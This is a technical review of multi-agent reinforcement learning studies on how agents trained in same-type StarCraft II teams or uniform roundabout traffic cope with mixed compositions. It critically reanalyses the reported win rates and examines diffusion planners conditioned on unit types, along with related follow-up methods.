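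The agents keep some useful skills in unfamiliar teams, since replacing one of them with an agent that acts at random makes the team considerably worse. But with five units a side, they keep few of those skills. Five agents from same-type training won 26% of random fights, while four agents trained in random teams won 22% alongside one that acted at random. Same-type training therefore lowered the win rate almost as much as having one team member act at random.

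### Two against two

In Duan and colleagues' table, unfamiliar mixes reduced performance from 0.64 to 0.44 with two units a side and from 0.63 to 0.42 with three. They call the three-unit drop drastic but not the two-unit drop, although the two are almost identical. Only the five-unit result is clearly worse.

They give two reasons why small teams should cope better. The first is that two units can form only a few combinations. The second is that after one agent dies, the survivor is back in a familiar situation, because it has already fought with each unit type separately. But the second reason holds only if the remaining enemies are the same type as the survivor. If a Stalker and a Zealot fight another Stalker and Zealot, and the learners' Zealot dies, the surviving Stalker still faces an enemy Zealot until that dies too. This never happened in training, where both sides always had the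 same single type.

More importantly, Duan and colleagues do not make clear whether the random test teams in the hard split included same-type ones. They describe the training and test supports as non-overlapping, which would mean they had removed same-type teams from the test. But they also say the test contains any composition of the three types, and do not mention removing any. This matters a great deal with two units a side, because 41.5% of random teams are then same-type.

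Suppose they left the same-type teams in, and the agents won those fights as often as they did in the separate same-type test. The two-a-side score is then a weighted average:

0.44 = 0.415 × 0.64 + 0.585 × *x*,

where *x* is the win rate in truly mixed teams. Solving for *x* gives about 0.30. The same calculation for the other team sizes gives:

| Units per side | Same-type share of random teams | Measured win rate | Implied win rate in mixed teams | Implied fall |
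|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.5% | 0.44 | 0.30 | 34 points |
| 3 | 18.3% | 0.42 | 0.37 | 26 points |
| 5 | 3.7% | 0.26 | 0.25 | 33 points |

On this reading, being mixed hurts a team of two about as much as a team of five, and the differences between the three falls are small enough to be chance. Larger teams would do worse on the hard split only because more of their test fights are unfamiliar. If Duan and colleagues did remove the same-type teams, the measured win rates need no correction and five-unit teams lose more. Separate win rates for each composition would show which reading is right, but the published results give only one average per setting.

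### Cars and bicycles on a roundabout

Duan and colleagues ran a similar test with a single learner in HighwayEnv, a driving simulator. The learner drives a car around a roundabout with four other vehicles, which follow fixed rules. In training, the other vehicles are either all cars or all bicycles, with equal probability. The test traffic is always two cars and two bicycles.

The two kinds of vehicle require different driving. In the simulator's units, a car is 5 long and travels at 23 to 25, while a bicycle is 2 long and travels at 4. Cars can also accelerate three times as hard. Because bicycles are so slow, Duan and colleagues changed the starting positions to make sure the ego agent would encounter them.

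| Method | Parameters | Crashes in mixed traffic | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 75,000 | 37.7 | 7.50 |
| Behaviour cloning, large network | 13.9 million | 37.3 | 7.71 |
| PPO | 149,000 | 36.0 | 8.19 |
| PPO, large networks | 27.8 million | 31.7 | 8.43 |

Only Duan's thesis reports the result for larger networks trained with PPO, the single-agent algorithm on which MAPPO is based. Networks about 190 times as large crashed four or five fewer times, a difference smaller than the error of 5.7 on the smaller version's score. A diffusion model that also received the vehicle types crashed 20 times, so many of the other methods' crashes were avoidable.

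The crash counts cover only mixed traffic, not all-car or all-bicycle traffic, so they don't measure how much worse the agents became when the mix changed. The experiment is still useful because it has no learning teammates. If a driver trained in this way makes avoidable mistakes in mixed traffic, the cause cannot be that its partners have forgotten how to cooperate.

Both the traffic and StarCraft tests contain some moments that require no generalisation, because the agent's view is familiar from training. When both bicycles are out of sight, the agent sees only cars, as it often did in training. Likewise, a Stalker may see only other Stalkers even when the mix of units in the battle is new. Duan argues that training and test observations remain distinct even when some vehicles are out of sight, unless the ego agent is alone, but this is true only of the traffic as a whole, not of what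 the agent sees.

### Do bad value estimates cause the failure?

Duan and colleagues argue that value estimates are unreliable for new combinations because the value network has no nearby training data. An algorithm that picks the action with the highest estimate may then pick a bad one, and an algorithm that uses the estimates to update its policy may make the policy worse.

Duan and colleagues' direct evidence comes from testing CQL (conservative Q-learning) on the roundabout. CQL learns from recordings instead of from its own driving. It estimates each action's Q-value, the return to expect after taking it, and deliberately keeps the estimates low for actions missing from the recordings. Duan and colleagues compared these estimates with the returns the agent then collected in mixed traffic, in both successful and failed runs. CQL gave mixed traffic about the same values as familiar traffic,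 which they interpret as a sign of memorisation. Duan's thesis adds a similar comparison for PPO.

This suggests that CQL's Q-values did not reflect the greater danger of mixed traffic. But a Q-value is an average over possible futures, and a single run can fall far from a correct average. If half the runs from some situation earn 10 and the other half earn 2, the correct estimate is 6, which is 4 too high for every failed run. A better test would compare the average estimate with the average return, in both familiar and mixed traffic.

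An estimate can also be wrong without changing what the agent does. Suppose braking is worth 6 and accelerating 3. Estimates of 9 and 6 are both too high, but the agent still brakes. It makes a mistake only if the errors reverse the order of the actions, which the comparison with returns does not measure. The training data matter too, and Duan and colleagues do not state what CQL was trained on. If it was trained only on successful runs, as their diffusion model was, its data contained no crashes and little else that would lead it to predict a low return.

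The explanation is weaker still for MAPPO in StarCraft. The critic affects the policy only during training, and in the hard split all training takes place in same-type teams, for which the critic has plenty of data. During the test, its estimates could be badly wrong for every mixed team without changing any of the agents' actions. These errors would matter only if the agents continued learning in mixed teams, which a zero-shot test rules out.

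Behaviour cloning provides a further check, because it copies recorded actions and has no value function. Its StarCraft results on the hard split are close to MAPPO's:

| Units per side | Behaviour cloning, same-type test | Behaviour cloning, random test | Fall | MAPPO's fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 17 points | 20 points |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 20 points | 21 points |
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.28 | 26 points | 32 points |

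Behaviour cloning loses 7, 2 and 4 points on the simple split. Like MAPPO, it has a large loss only after same-type training.

One complication is that the recordings came from MAPPO agents, so value estimates had shaped the actions that behaviour cloning copied. But those estimates were for familiar teams, so errors in valuing mixed teams could not have affected the recordings. The other complication is that Duan and colleagues do not say how many units behaviour cloning controlled. If it controlled only one and MAPPO ran the others, much of the fall in its performance would be due to MAPPO. This ambiguity does not arise in the roundabout, which has only one learner. Behaviour cloning and PPO crashed about equally often there (37.7 and 36.0 times).

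Bad estimates could still explain why CQL crashes, since CQL uses them to choose its actions. They are not needed to explain the results for MAPPO or behaviour cloning.

### Familiar inputs in unfamiliar combinations

A simpler explanation is that the policy network has never received such a combination of inputs. In same-type training, an agent's own type always matches the type of every other unit it can see. The network can therefore learn to base its tactics on any of these inputs, and training does not favour the right one.

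In a made-up example with three units a side, the network counts each Zealot it sees as +1 and each Stalker as −1, including its own unit, and charges if the total is positive. The total is +6 in an all-Zealot fight, so every unit charges, and −6 in an all-Stalker fight, so every unit keeps its distance. This rule works perfectly in training, and so does one that depends only on the agent's own type.

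If each side instead has one Stalker and two Zealots, the total is +2, so under the counting rule the Stalker charges and gives up the advantage of its long range. Under the own-type rule it stays back. Both networks would have scored identically in training, and a critic that was perfectly accurate on same-type fights could not have distinguished them.

Real policies are more complicated, and nobody has shown that MAPPO learned a rule like this, but the idea fits the main results. It predicts failure with or without a value function, and it predicts that practice in random teams will help, because the agent's own type and its companions' types then vary separately. It also predicts that mistakes will be concentrated among units of the less common type, which researchers could check from recordings of the fights. In a team of four Stalkers and one Zealot, for example, the Zealot should be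 the one that hangs back.

Even an agent that relies on its own type could fail, because some mixed fights need tactics that same-type fights never teach, such as shooting from behind a line of friendly Zealots. Win rates alone don't show whether an agent chose the wrong familiar tactic or lacked the right one.

### Teammates who are also out of their depth

Even an ego agent that adapted perfectly to the new mix would still depend on teammates that had not adapted. In tests with a familiar team of five, having one member act at random cut the win rate from 0.58 to 0.14. An agent in an unfamiliar team is surely better than a random one, but several agents making occasional mistakes could do similar damage.

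The best available evidence comes from an experiment in which Duan and colleagues had their diffusion model control one of the five units in an unfamiliar team. The win rate on the hard split rose from 0.26 to 0.32, half of the 0.64 that MAPPO reaches after training in random teams. The other four agents may have limited the team's win rate, but the result would look the same if the diffusion model had also adapted poorly.

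A cleaner experiment would place one agent from same-type training among four trained in random teams. If the team still won about 64% of random fights, the agent's own unfamiliarity with mixed teams would matter little, and most of the original drop in win rate would come from several agents failing together. But agents from different training runs may have different habits and cooperate badly even in a familiar mix. The experimenter would first have to swap agents between two teams that had both trained on random compositions, to measure how much changing teammates alone lowers the win rate.

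The enemies' types change along with the teammates', so mixed enemies could also explain part of the 32-point fall with five units. Teammates and enemies probably both matter. When Ellis and colleagues tried to reconstruct the value estimates of QMIX teams trained on SMACv2, hiding all information about either the allies or the enemies caused substantial errors.

Testing the two effects separately would make the fights uneven. Five Stalkers facing a mixed army might lose often because they are the weaker force, however well they play. Each pairing would therefore need its own baseline, the win rate of agents trained on that exact matchup.

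## Planning with a diffusion model told which unit types are present

Duan and colleagues tried to recover some of the lost win rate by replacing one MAPPO agent in each team with a planner. The planner is a diffusion model, the kind of network used in many image generators, and it receives the unit types present as a separate input. On the hard split, where agents train in same-type teams and then fight in random ones, the planner raised the win rate by 7 points with three units a side and by 6 with five, but didn't help with two. Their tests of the planner's separate parts suggest that the type labels make it better at fighting in general, but give little sign that the labels make new mixes easier to handle.

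### How a diffusion model works

A diffusion model learns to produce new data, such as pictures, by learning to remove noise. Write a training example as a list of numbers, *x*₀. A fixed formula blends it with random noise ε:

*x*ₖ = √ᾱₖ · *x*₀ + √(1 − ᾱₖ) · ε.

As the step number *k* rises from 1 to *K*, ᾱₖ falls from almost 1 to almost 0, so the blend at step *K* is almost entirely noise. When ᾱₖ is 0.64, the blend is 0.8 times the example plus 0.6 times the noise.

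A network receives *x*ₖ and *k* and has to guess ε. Training reduces the squared difference between this guess, written ε_θ, and the noise that actually went in. To produce something new, the model starts from pure noise and works backwards:

*x*ₖ₋₁ = [*x*ₖ − (1 − αₖ) / √(1 − ᾱₖ) · ε_θ(*x*ₖ, *k*)] / √αₖ + σₖη,

where αₖ = ᾱₖ / ᾱₖ₋₁. Each step subtracts part of the predicted noise, rescales the result and adds a little fresh noise η, with σₖ setting the amount.

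Because the process starts from random numbers, the same model can produce different outputs from the same input, which is useful when there are several good outputs. Suppose half of the recorded drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right. A network trained to predict one steering angle with the smallest squared error will aim for the middle and hit the obstacle, whereas a diffusion model can produce either of the recorded choices. The problem is smaller in StarCraft, where an ordinary policy already assigns a probability to each possible action.

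### From recorded victories to a plan

The planner learns by behaviour cloning, without a reward. For StarCraft, Duan and colleagues recorded 240,000 fights that MAPPO teams had won. Each unit's view of a fight counts as one training sample, so fights with five units a side give 1.2 million samples.

Each sample is a table with one column per game step. The upper part of each column holds what the unit observed, and the lower part holds what it did. The diffusion model learns to produce whole tables, so it predicts the unit's future observations as well as its actions. A table covers 40 game steps when each side has five units and 32 when each side has three.

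The model receives the unit types as a separate input. A small program extracts them from the current observation, and the model turns them into embeddings, which are lists of numbers learned along with the rest of the model. The other methods' observations also include the unit types, so the planner gets no extra information, only the same types a second time in a more explicit form.

After most blocks of the network, a cross-attention layer compares each stretch of the plan with every embedding, weights each embedding by how well it matches, and adds the weighted sum to the numbers representing that stretch. In principle, this lets the part of the plan that deals with an approaching enemy depend mainly on that enemy's type.

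During a fight, the planner does the following at every game step:

1. It fills an empty table with random noise.
2. It overwrites the observation in the first column with what the unit sees now.
3. It predicts the noise in the table with and without the unit types, combines the two predictions and removes some noise.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has done 256 rounds.
5. It carries out the first action, discards the rest of the plan and starts again from the next observation.

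Step 2 inserts the observation into the table so that the plan fits the real situation. The journal paper inserts it unchanged, while Duan's thesis first adds as much noise to it as the rest of the table has at that point.

The combination in step 3 is called classifier-free guidance. If *z* stands for the embedded unit types, the model uses

ε̃ = (1 + λ) ε_θ(*x*ₖ, *z*, *k*) − λ ε_θ(*x*ₖ, *k*).

A single network can make both predictions because training hides the types in 10% of cases. With λ = 0, the planner uses the prediction made with the types. A larger λ exaggerates the difference that the types make. If the model predicts 0.5 for some entry with the types and 0.3 without them, λ = 1 gives 0.7. Duan and colleagues list four values of λ for StarCraft, from 0.7 to 1.5, but do not say which one produced the published scores. If they chose the best of the four on the test fights, the scores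 are somewhat inflated.

### What the density theorem proves

Duan and colleagues also offer a theorem about why diffusion models might cope with new combinations. It concerns *p*_θ(*s*), the probability density the model assigns to a state *s*, which measures how often the model generates states close to *s*.

One assumption is that all states made of known elements, including combinations missing from training, lie on a flat surface *M* inside the much larger space of possible lists of numbers. The encoded lists of elements must match the points of this surface one to one. The theorem also assumes a well-trained model. At each step, its denoiser has to shrink any difference in directions that lead off the surface, which pulls samples towards *M*, and it must not mix movement along the surface with movement away from it. Then

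*p*_θ(*s*) ≥ *C* exp(−‖*W*_M(*s* − μ₀)‖² / 2σ_M² − ‖*W*_⊥*s*‖² / 2σ_⊥²).

*W*_M gives the component of a state along the surface, and *W*_⊥ gives the component perpendicular to it. The point μ₀ is the denoiser's endpoint when it starts at zero and adds no noise, σ_M and σ_⊥ are widths, and *C* is a positive constant. The proof goes through the denoising steps one by one, starting from the initial noise, which has a bell-shaped density. Applying the denoiser rescales the bell and adding fresh noise widens it, so the density still has a bell-shaped lower bound after every step.

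A new combination of known elements lies on *M*, so its second term is zero and the theorem guarantees it some density. This guarantee is weak because each denoising step adds noise that can take any value, so the model gives some density to every list of numbers, including meaningless ones. Duan and colleagues conclude that a well-trained model concentrates on valid combinations, but this does not follow from a lower limit, because the true density away from the surface could be far above it. The thesis has a simpler version of the theorem that guarantees only a non-zero probability, which Duan acknowledges there can be extremely close to zero for states far from the training data.

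The formula doesn't include the training teams. The theorem depends on the assumption that training produced a denoiser that pulls towards the right surface, and training on same-type teams does little to ensure this. Suppose there are two slots and two unit types, with type A written as 0 and type B as 1. The training teams AA and BB are the points (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the smallest flat surface that contains both is the diagonal line through them. The mixed team AB is (0, 1), which lies off that line. A denoiser that had learned to pull towards the diagonal would move AB towards (½, ½), a team of two units that are each half A and half B. The theorem excludes this problem by requiring *M* to contain the mixed teams.

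Even a model that met both assumptions might choose bad actions, because the theorem only covers generating states. In the earlier example of two worlds that look the same in training, a model could assign high density to the mixed pair in both worlds and still choose the wrong move in one of them. Duan's thesis states as an assumption that actions generated for new combinations will still fit how the environment works, while the journal paper presents this as a consequence of the training method.

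Duan and colleagues concede that their trained model may not satisfy the theorem's assumptions. They consider a flat surface natural for positions in a two-dimensional maze, but think complex environments would need a powerful encoder to create one. The theorem is therefore best read as motivation for the design, and the case for the planner depends on the experiments.

### One planner in a MAPPO team

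These are the StarCraft win rates after same-type training, with the scores of MAPPO teams trained in random teams for comparison:

| Units per side | Same-type test: all MAPPO | Same-type test: one planner | Random test: all MAPPO | Random test: one planner | Random test: MAPPO trained in random teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
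| 5 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.64 |

With three units a side, the planner closes 7 points of the 16-point gap between the two kinds of MAPPO training, or about 44%. With five, it closes 6 of 38 points, or about 16%. Duan and colleagues report the gains as 16.7% and 23.1% of MAPPO's win rate. The five-unit gain is larger by this measure, although it is smaller in points, because MAPPO started from a lower win rate. One agent may be unable to close the whole gap, since its teammates are also in an unfamiliar mix.

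The standard error of about 4 points from chance alone, estimated earlier for MAPPO's scores, applies here too, so neither the three-unit gain nor the five-unit gain reaches two standard errors. The published errors are 0.02 for both three-unit scores, and 0.05 and 0.04 for the five-unit scores. Judged by these alone, the three-unit gain looks solid but the five-unit gain doesn't. With two units, the planner lowers the win rate by 3 points. On the simple split, where agents train in random teams and fight in same-type ones, it changes the win rate by −8, +7 and +2 points as the teams get larger. The planner probably helps with three units a side, but its benefit at other team sizes is uncertain.

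The result is clearer on the roundabout, which has no learning teammates. In mixed traffic, the planner crashed 20.0 times, compared with 36.0 for PPO and 37.3 for a behaviour-cloning network of about the same size.

PPO may have had a harder task, though, because it had to learn one policy for driving among cars and among bicycles. The planner learned from 320,000 successful runs by two specialists, one trained among cars and the other among bicycles. Training on the specialists' runs is unlikely to explain the whole difference, since the behaviour-cloning networks presumably learned from the same recordings and still crashed as often as PPO.

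### Does knowing the unit types help with new mixes?

Duan and colleagues tested the planner without the separate type input, and with a simpler way of supplying it. The simpler version, concatenation, attaches the types to the input that tells the network how noisy the plan is. The two versions are nearly the same size, at about 154 million parameters each. These are the win rates after same-type training:

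| Units per side | Test teams | No type input | Concatenation | Cross-attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Same-type | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 2 | Random | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| 3 | Same-type | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| 3 | Random | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| 5 | Same-type | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| 5 | Random | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.30 |

The type input improves the planner in familiar teams as well as unfamiliar ones. With three units a side, cross-attention adds 21 points to the win rate in both same-type and random teams. With two and five units, it adds more in the same-type teams. The type input therefore does not reduce the fall in win rate from familiar to random teams. The fall is 12 points either way with three units, and it grows from 9 to 22 points with two units and from 20 to 28 with five. Part of this may be because a higher starting win rate leaves room for a larger fall. But even when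 the fall is measured as a share of the starting win rate, cross-attention reduces it only with three units a side.

This is surprising if the labels help by giving the planner information about new mixes, since in a same-type team they add nothing to what an agent's own type already implies. One possible explanation is that the version without type input also loses guidance, because the two predictions in the guidance formula become identical and λ has no effect. Testing the labels with λ = 0 would separate the two effects.

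This table is also inconsistent with the main results. Cross-attention scores 0.30 here in random five-unit teams, but the planner's score in the main table is 0.32, which matches concatenation. The main table's score for same-type teams, 0.55, also matches concatenation, so the main table may combine results from two designs. With the cross-attention score, the five-unit gain shrinks to 4 points, or about 11% of the gap.

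Duan and colleagues write that cross-attention beats concatenation in three of four tests with a change of teams. Their published figures, given to two decimals, show it ahead in two, tied in one and behind in one. It also does worse in both of the two-unit tests, so there is little reason to prefer it.

On the roundabout, Duan replaced the vehicle labels with random ones. Crashes rose from 19.7 to 24.3, still well below PPO's 36.0. The labels therefore seem to account for less than a third of the planner's advantage. This test could understate the labels' importance, because the true vehicle types remained visible in the observation and some random labels must have been correct by chance. The rest must come from something else, such as planning several steps ahead or the diffusion process.

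Labels matter much more in a maze experiment, where the elements are positions and the model draws a complete route at once. Without labels, the model failed to produce valid routes between new start and end points. When Duan and colleagues gave it three waypoints as labels, in a new combination, it drew a valid route through them. But three evenly spaced waypoints reveal much of the route, while a list of unit types reveals far less about how to win a fight. Somebody also has to know where to put the waypoints.

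### What the planner expects to happen

The planner predicts future observations, so Duan and colleagues could draw the predicted fight. They kept the current state fixed and changed only the type labels. When all the labels were set to a short-range unit, the predicted units closed in and clustered, and when all were set to a long-range unit, they attacked from a distance. The labels determined the unit types and tactics in the prediction, but starting positions and health still came from the real observation.

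These pictures show that the labels affect the model's predictions so strongly that a wrong label makes it predict the wrong kind of unit. But the altered labels always gave every unit the same type, as in same-type training, so they are a weak test of the claim by Duan and colleagues that the model takes states apart and recombines them. They also do not report how accurate the predictions were. A better test would label some units as short-range and others as long-range, then compare the predicted fight with a real one.

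### Why more planners made the team worse

Replacing one MAPPO agent with a planner helped in the five-unit hard split, but replacing a second lowered the win rate. Duan and colleagues suggest two reasons. MAPPO agents learn to cooperate, and planners that each act from their own point of view disrupt this. Each planner has also learned only from teams in which everyone else was a MAPPO agent, so a second planner is an unfamiliar teammate.

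Random sampling could make this worse. Suppose a team can win by attacking either of two enemies, as long as everyone picks the same one. If five planners each choose at random, they all agree in only one fight out of 16 on average. MAPPO agents could avoid this by learning a shared habit during training. The recordings might contain the same habit, so random sampling is only a possible cause.

In *Graph Diffusion for Robust Multi-Agent Coordination*, Zeng, Su and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier diffusion methods for mostly handling each agent's trajectory separately and neglecting coordination. *MADiff* (2023) instead trains on the trajectories of the whole team, and each agent predicts what its teammates will do while it plans its own moves. *ToMCAT* (2025) extends this method with information that an agent has inferred about its teammates' characteristics, so that the agent can adapt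 to them during the task.

### A whole team of planners

*Graph-Conditioned Diffusion for Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Pimentel, Cho and colleagues, 2026) is the closest follow-up. Its method, GCD, controls each unit with a diffusion planner. A graph records which units can see each other and what type each one is. At each denoising step, every agent encodes its unfinished plan as a message and combines it with the messages from visible teammates. The combined message replaces the type labels used in Duan and colleagues' planner. GCD also conditions on the team's return, so it can learn from mediocre recordings and still plan for good results.

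Pimentel and colleagues write the guidance formula in another form. They start from the prediction without conditioning and add ω times the difference that conditioning makes, which matches the earlier formula if ω = 1 + λ. Unlike Duan and colleagues, they generate only future observations. A second network then predicts the action that would lead from the present observation to the next one. They chose this design because StarCraft actions are discrete, while diffusion works on continuous numbers. They suspect that errors in this second network limit GCD's performance.

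They trained GCD on six five-unit compositions per race, each with two units of one type and three of another, such as two Stalkers and three Zealots. For each composition, they trained an expert team and recorded 600 fights, including defeats. They then tested GCD on 14 other compositions. The compositions not used in training have all three types, a 4–1 split or only one type. They count 20 compositions in all, although five slots and three types allow 21.

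This out-of-combination test is easier than the hard split. The six training teams include every pair of types, so training already covers a Stalker fighting beside a Zealot and beside a Colossus. Many of the test teams are new because they add a third type or use a different ratio.

| Scenario | Training compositions where GCD beat every rival | New compositions where GCD beat every rival | Average gain over rivals on new compositions |
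|---|---|---|---|
| Terran, 5 against 5 | 4 of 6 | 10 of 14 | 26.8% to 221.4% |
| Protoss, 5 against 5 | 5 of 6 | 10 of 14 | 7.4% to 89.5% |

The methods compared with GCD all learned from the same recordings. They included the standard version of *MADiff* and a version with access to every agent's information, and GCD beat both on average. GCD's agents receive only what nearby teammates send them, so more information alone cannot explain its advantage. The percentage gains are relative, so a 7.4% gain on a win rate of 0.30 would be about 2 percentage points.

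The strongest competing methods were ordinary algorithms that learn conservative value estimates from recordings. They did better than two methods designed to transfer skills between tasks, which counts against the idea that value estimates are the main reason agents fail in new teams. Pimentel and colleagues did not test agents that learn by fighting, such as MAPPO, so their results don't show whether GCD would beat the agents that Duan and colleagues tried to improve.

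Three of the four new Terran teams on which GCD lost to a rival had many Medivacs, which heal but cannot attack. Pimentel and colleagues suggest that in the Protoss scenario a Colossus can decide a fight alone, so cooperation adds less.

They also removed the unit types from the observations and compared two versions of GCD. One treated messages from all types alike, so it had no type information. The other used separate connections for each pair of types, which restored that information through the graph. In the Protoss scenario, the separate connections raised the average win rate by 11 percentage points on both training compositions (from 0.227 to 0.337) and new ones (from 0.150 to 0.260). In the Terran scenario, the gain was about 11 points on training compositions and 7 on new ones. As in Duan and colleagues' ablations, knowing the types improved the planners, but no more in new teams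 than in familiar ones.

*Train-Small Deploy-Large* (2026) changes the number of agents instead of their types. Its diffusion planner learns to guide a few robots without collisions and then handles larger groups with what the paper describes as "acceptable success". This is encouraging for transfer to a new team size, but it provides little evidence about mixed armies, where an added unit may need different tactics from the rest.

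### Recombining or remembering

A planner could outperform MAPPO in mixed teams without combining what it learned about different unit types. For example, a planner controlling a Stalker might reproduce a plan from an all-Stalker fight, in which the Stalker keeps its distance. That would often be right in a mixed team too, so the win rate might rise even though the planner took no account of its teammates.

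He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, found this kind of recall in a robot that learned to pick up a cup. They recorded 30 demonstrations with the cup in different places, then tested the robot with the cup between those places. The robot almost exactly repeated a movement from one of the demonstrations, rather than blending nearby movements as a policy that generalised should have. It repeated a demonstrated movement even when the camera showed a picture of a cat or a dog.

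They then built a policy that looks up the most similar training image and replays the recorded movement. On fairly small datasets, it performed as well as the diffusion policy with 0.34% of its computing time per decision.

The StarCraft planner had 1.2 million samples instead of 30 demonstrations, and He and colleagues think that diffusion policies may begin to generalise with much more data. But the 1.2 million samples in the hard split all come from same-type fights, so the planner never trains on a mixed fight. Comparing its moves in mixed fights with the nearest recorded plans would directly check whether it generalises. If they were nearly identical, the planner would be reproducing its training data. Duan and colleagues do not report this comparison.

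Image generation offers clearer evidence about when diffusion models recombine. Bradley (2025), in *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, tested whether models could generate scenes with more objects than any training picture contained. Only some could. Those models denoised each part of the picture using only a few nearby pixels and a few of the instructions. When Bradley forced a failing model to work in this local way, it succeeded too.

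If the same holds for battle plans, a planner should generalise best when each unit's future depends on only a few other units. This condition fits a fight between scattered pairs better than one where a healer changes how long everyone survives or a line of Zealots protects all the Stalkers behind it. Cross-attention lets the planner focus on a few units but does not force it to.

It is also unclear whether diffusion itself is responsible for the gains. *Much Ado About Noising* (2025) questions whether generative robot policies learn several distinct ways to act on popular benchmarks, including those thought to require it. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) cites a robot benchmark on which direct prediction and diffusion had similar average success rates, and concludes that choosing between them requires evidence from the specific task.

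The StarCraft experiments lack a comparison between the diffusion planner and a network of the same size that receives the same type embeddings but predicts the 40-step plan directly, without removing noise. The closest comparison is with the large behaviour-cloning network on the roundabout, but that network matches the planner only in size.

### Computing costs and unknown units

The planner takes much longer to train than MAPPO. On a single graphics card, Duan and colleagues needed 98 hours to train it with five units a side, compared with 9 hours for MAPPO. Training the planner took 70 hours with three units a side and 48 hours with two. The planner also needs recordings from trained MAPPO agents, so the time spent training those agents adds to the total.

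The planner is also slow during the fight. Each action takes 256 denoising rounds with two predictions each, 512 in all, and the planner uses only the first move of the resulting plan. In GCD, the agents must also exchange messages in each round, although Pimentel and colleagues use a sampling method that needs fewer rounds.

Duan developed a faster alternative in the second half of the thesis. A student network learns to reproduce in one step what a diffusion model does in many, and a separate reward model steers it towards better actions. The student produced actions up to 142 times as fast as the diffusion planner it was compared with. On three maze tasks, it averaged 133.4 points, against 132.6 for a diffusion model that took 100 steps. These were single-agent tasks without new combinations of elements, so it is unknown whether the student would keep the planner's advantage in a mixed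 team.

Speed would not help the planner handle a new unit type. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that the planner has difficulty with unseen elements, and the embeddings may explain why. Training adjusts a type's embedding only when that type appears in the recordings, so the embedding of an unseen type keeps its arbitrary starting values.

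## Tests with held-out teams in which agents are told each other's abilities

A description of a new kind of teammate might help an agent where an untrained embedding can't. The agent could receive its teammates' speed, strength or weapon range as numbers and adjust its behaviour to suit. Several groups have tested this in teams held out from training. The descriptions helped robots that carry loads or spread out sensors, but did little for mixed armies in StarCraft II.

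### Learning what the numbers mean

Mahajan and colleagues call the main difficulty grounding. Even an accurate description of a teammate is useless until the network has learned from rewards what the numbers in it mean, for example that a 6 in the capability vector goes with a teammate that can shoot from the back of the group.

One-hot labels and measured attributes differ in what a network can do with a newcomer. The first layer of a typical network computes

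*h* = *Wx* + *b*,

where *x* is the input, *W* is a table of weights and *b* is a list of constants. The one-hot label for type *k* adds column *k* of *W* to the result. Training changes that column by an amount proportional to *x*ₖ, which is always 0 if type *k* never appears, so the column keeps its random starting values. When such a unit turns up in a test, the network adds those random numbers to everything else it has computed, which could be worse than having no label at all.

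With measured attributes, all units use the same columns. A network trained on units with ranges of 2 and 6 processes a range of 4 with weights that training has already adjusted, and its output will often fall between its outputs for 2 and 6. That output may be wrong. A unit with a range of 4 can outshoot an enemy with a range of 3 but not one with a range of 5, so the best tactic can change abruptly between known values. A range of 10 is riskier still, because it lies outside the range of values used in training.

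Telling agents their teammates' attributes doesn't remove the problem with same-type training, because those attributes still always match the agent's own. Cao, An and colleagues (2026) make this point in *One Policy, Many Bodies* about simulated humanoids that carry a table together, so they teach the basic skills in same-body teams and then continue training in mixed ones.

### Predators of different strengths

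Mahajan and colleagues ran the first of these tests in their predator-prey game, with four predators and four prey on an 8 × 8 grid. Each predator has a strength and each prey has a health value. If the combined strength of the predators attacking a prey in the same step is at least equal to its health, the team earns 1 point and a new prey appears. Otherwise, the team may receive a small penalty. The game lasts 100 steps.

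| Test | Health of the prey in training | Training teams | Test teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| New teams | 2, 2, 2, 3 | [2,3,2,3], [1,2,1,2] | [1,1,2,3], [1,1,1,3] |
| New strength | 1, 2, 3, 4 | [1,2,2,3], [1,1,2,2], [1,3,2,1] | [1,1,1,4], [1,1,2,4], [1,1,3,4] |

The first test is out-of-combination because strengths 1, 2 and 3 all occur in training. The second adds a predator of strength 4, which does not occur in training.

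The first test measures the generalisation gap by comparing the training team [1,2,1,2] with the test team [1,1,1,3]. Both have a total strength of 6, but they have to hunt differently. In the training team, five of the six possible pairs can catch a prey with health 3. In the test team, only the three pairs that include the strongest predator can, and that predator can also catch the prey alone.

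The tests covered four algorithms, each trained with and without information about teammates' strengths: QMIX, VDN (a simpler relative of QMIX that just adds up the agents' values), MAPPO, and independent PPO, a counterpart to MAPPO in which each agent learns independently.

In the new teams, telling agents each other's strengths raised returns and narrowed the generalisation gap, with the largest gains for QMIX and VDN. The two PPO methods also had a small gap, but they hunted worse overall. Mahajan and colleagues suspect that these methods made no use of the extra information.

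The benefit of this information is a little surprising. With only two training teams, a network could use the list of strengths just to identify the team, and memorise one way of hunting for each. The gain in new teams suggests that QMIX and VDN learned something more general, though perhaps only that strong predators can attack with less help.

When a predator of strength 4 joined, the result reversed. Agents that were told the strengths did slightly worse than agents that weren't, and their generalisation gap was larger. The new teams should have been easy for agents that could interpret the numbers, because a predator of strength 4 can catch any prey alone. Mahajan and colleagues conclude that the agents had not linked the numbers to what predators could do and probably treated them as noise.

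### StarCraft armies with labelled types

Their StarCraft experiments used ten units a side, with the same composition for both armies and one-hot labels for the unit types. In the easier Protoss version, agents trained on 27 compositions with one, two or three types and were tested on 8 others. In the hard version, they trained on 21 compositions, all with two types. The 14 test compositions had either one type or three, such as four Stalkers, three Zealots and three Colossi. Duan and colleagues used a different hard split, in which agents trained in same-type teams.

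The labels gave little advantage, least of all in the hard version, where win rates were low. Untrained weights can't explain this, because all three types, and every pair of types, appeared in training. Limited vision can't explain it either, because Mahajan and colleagues had extended the agents' vision to cover the whole battlefield. The generalisation gap was often small, but this isn't a sign of success, because agents that already lose many of their training fights have little room to do worse.

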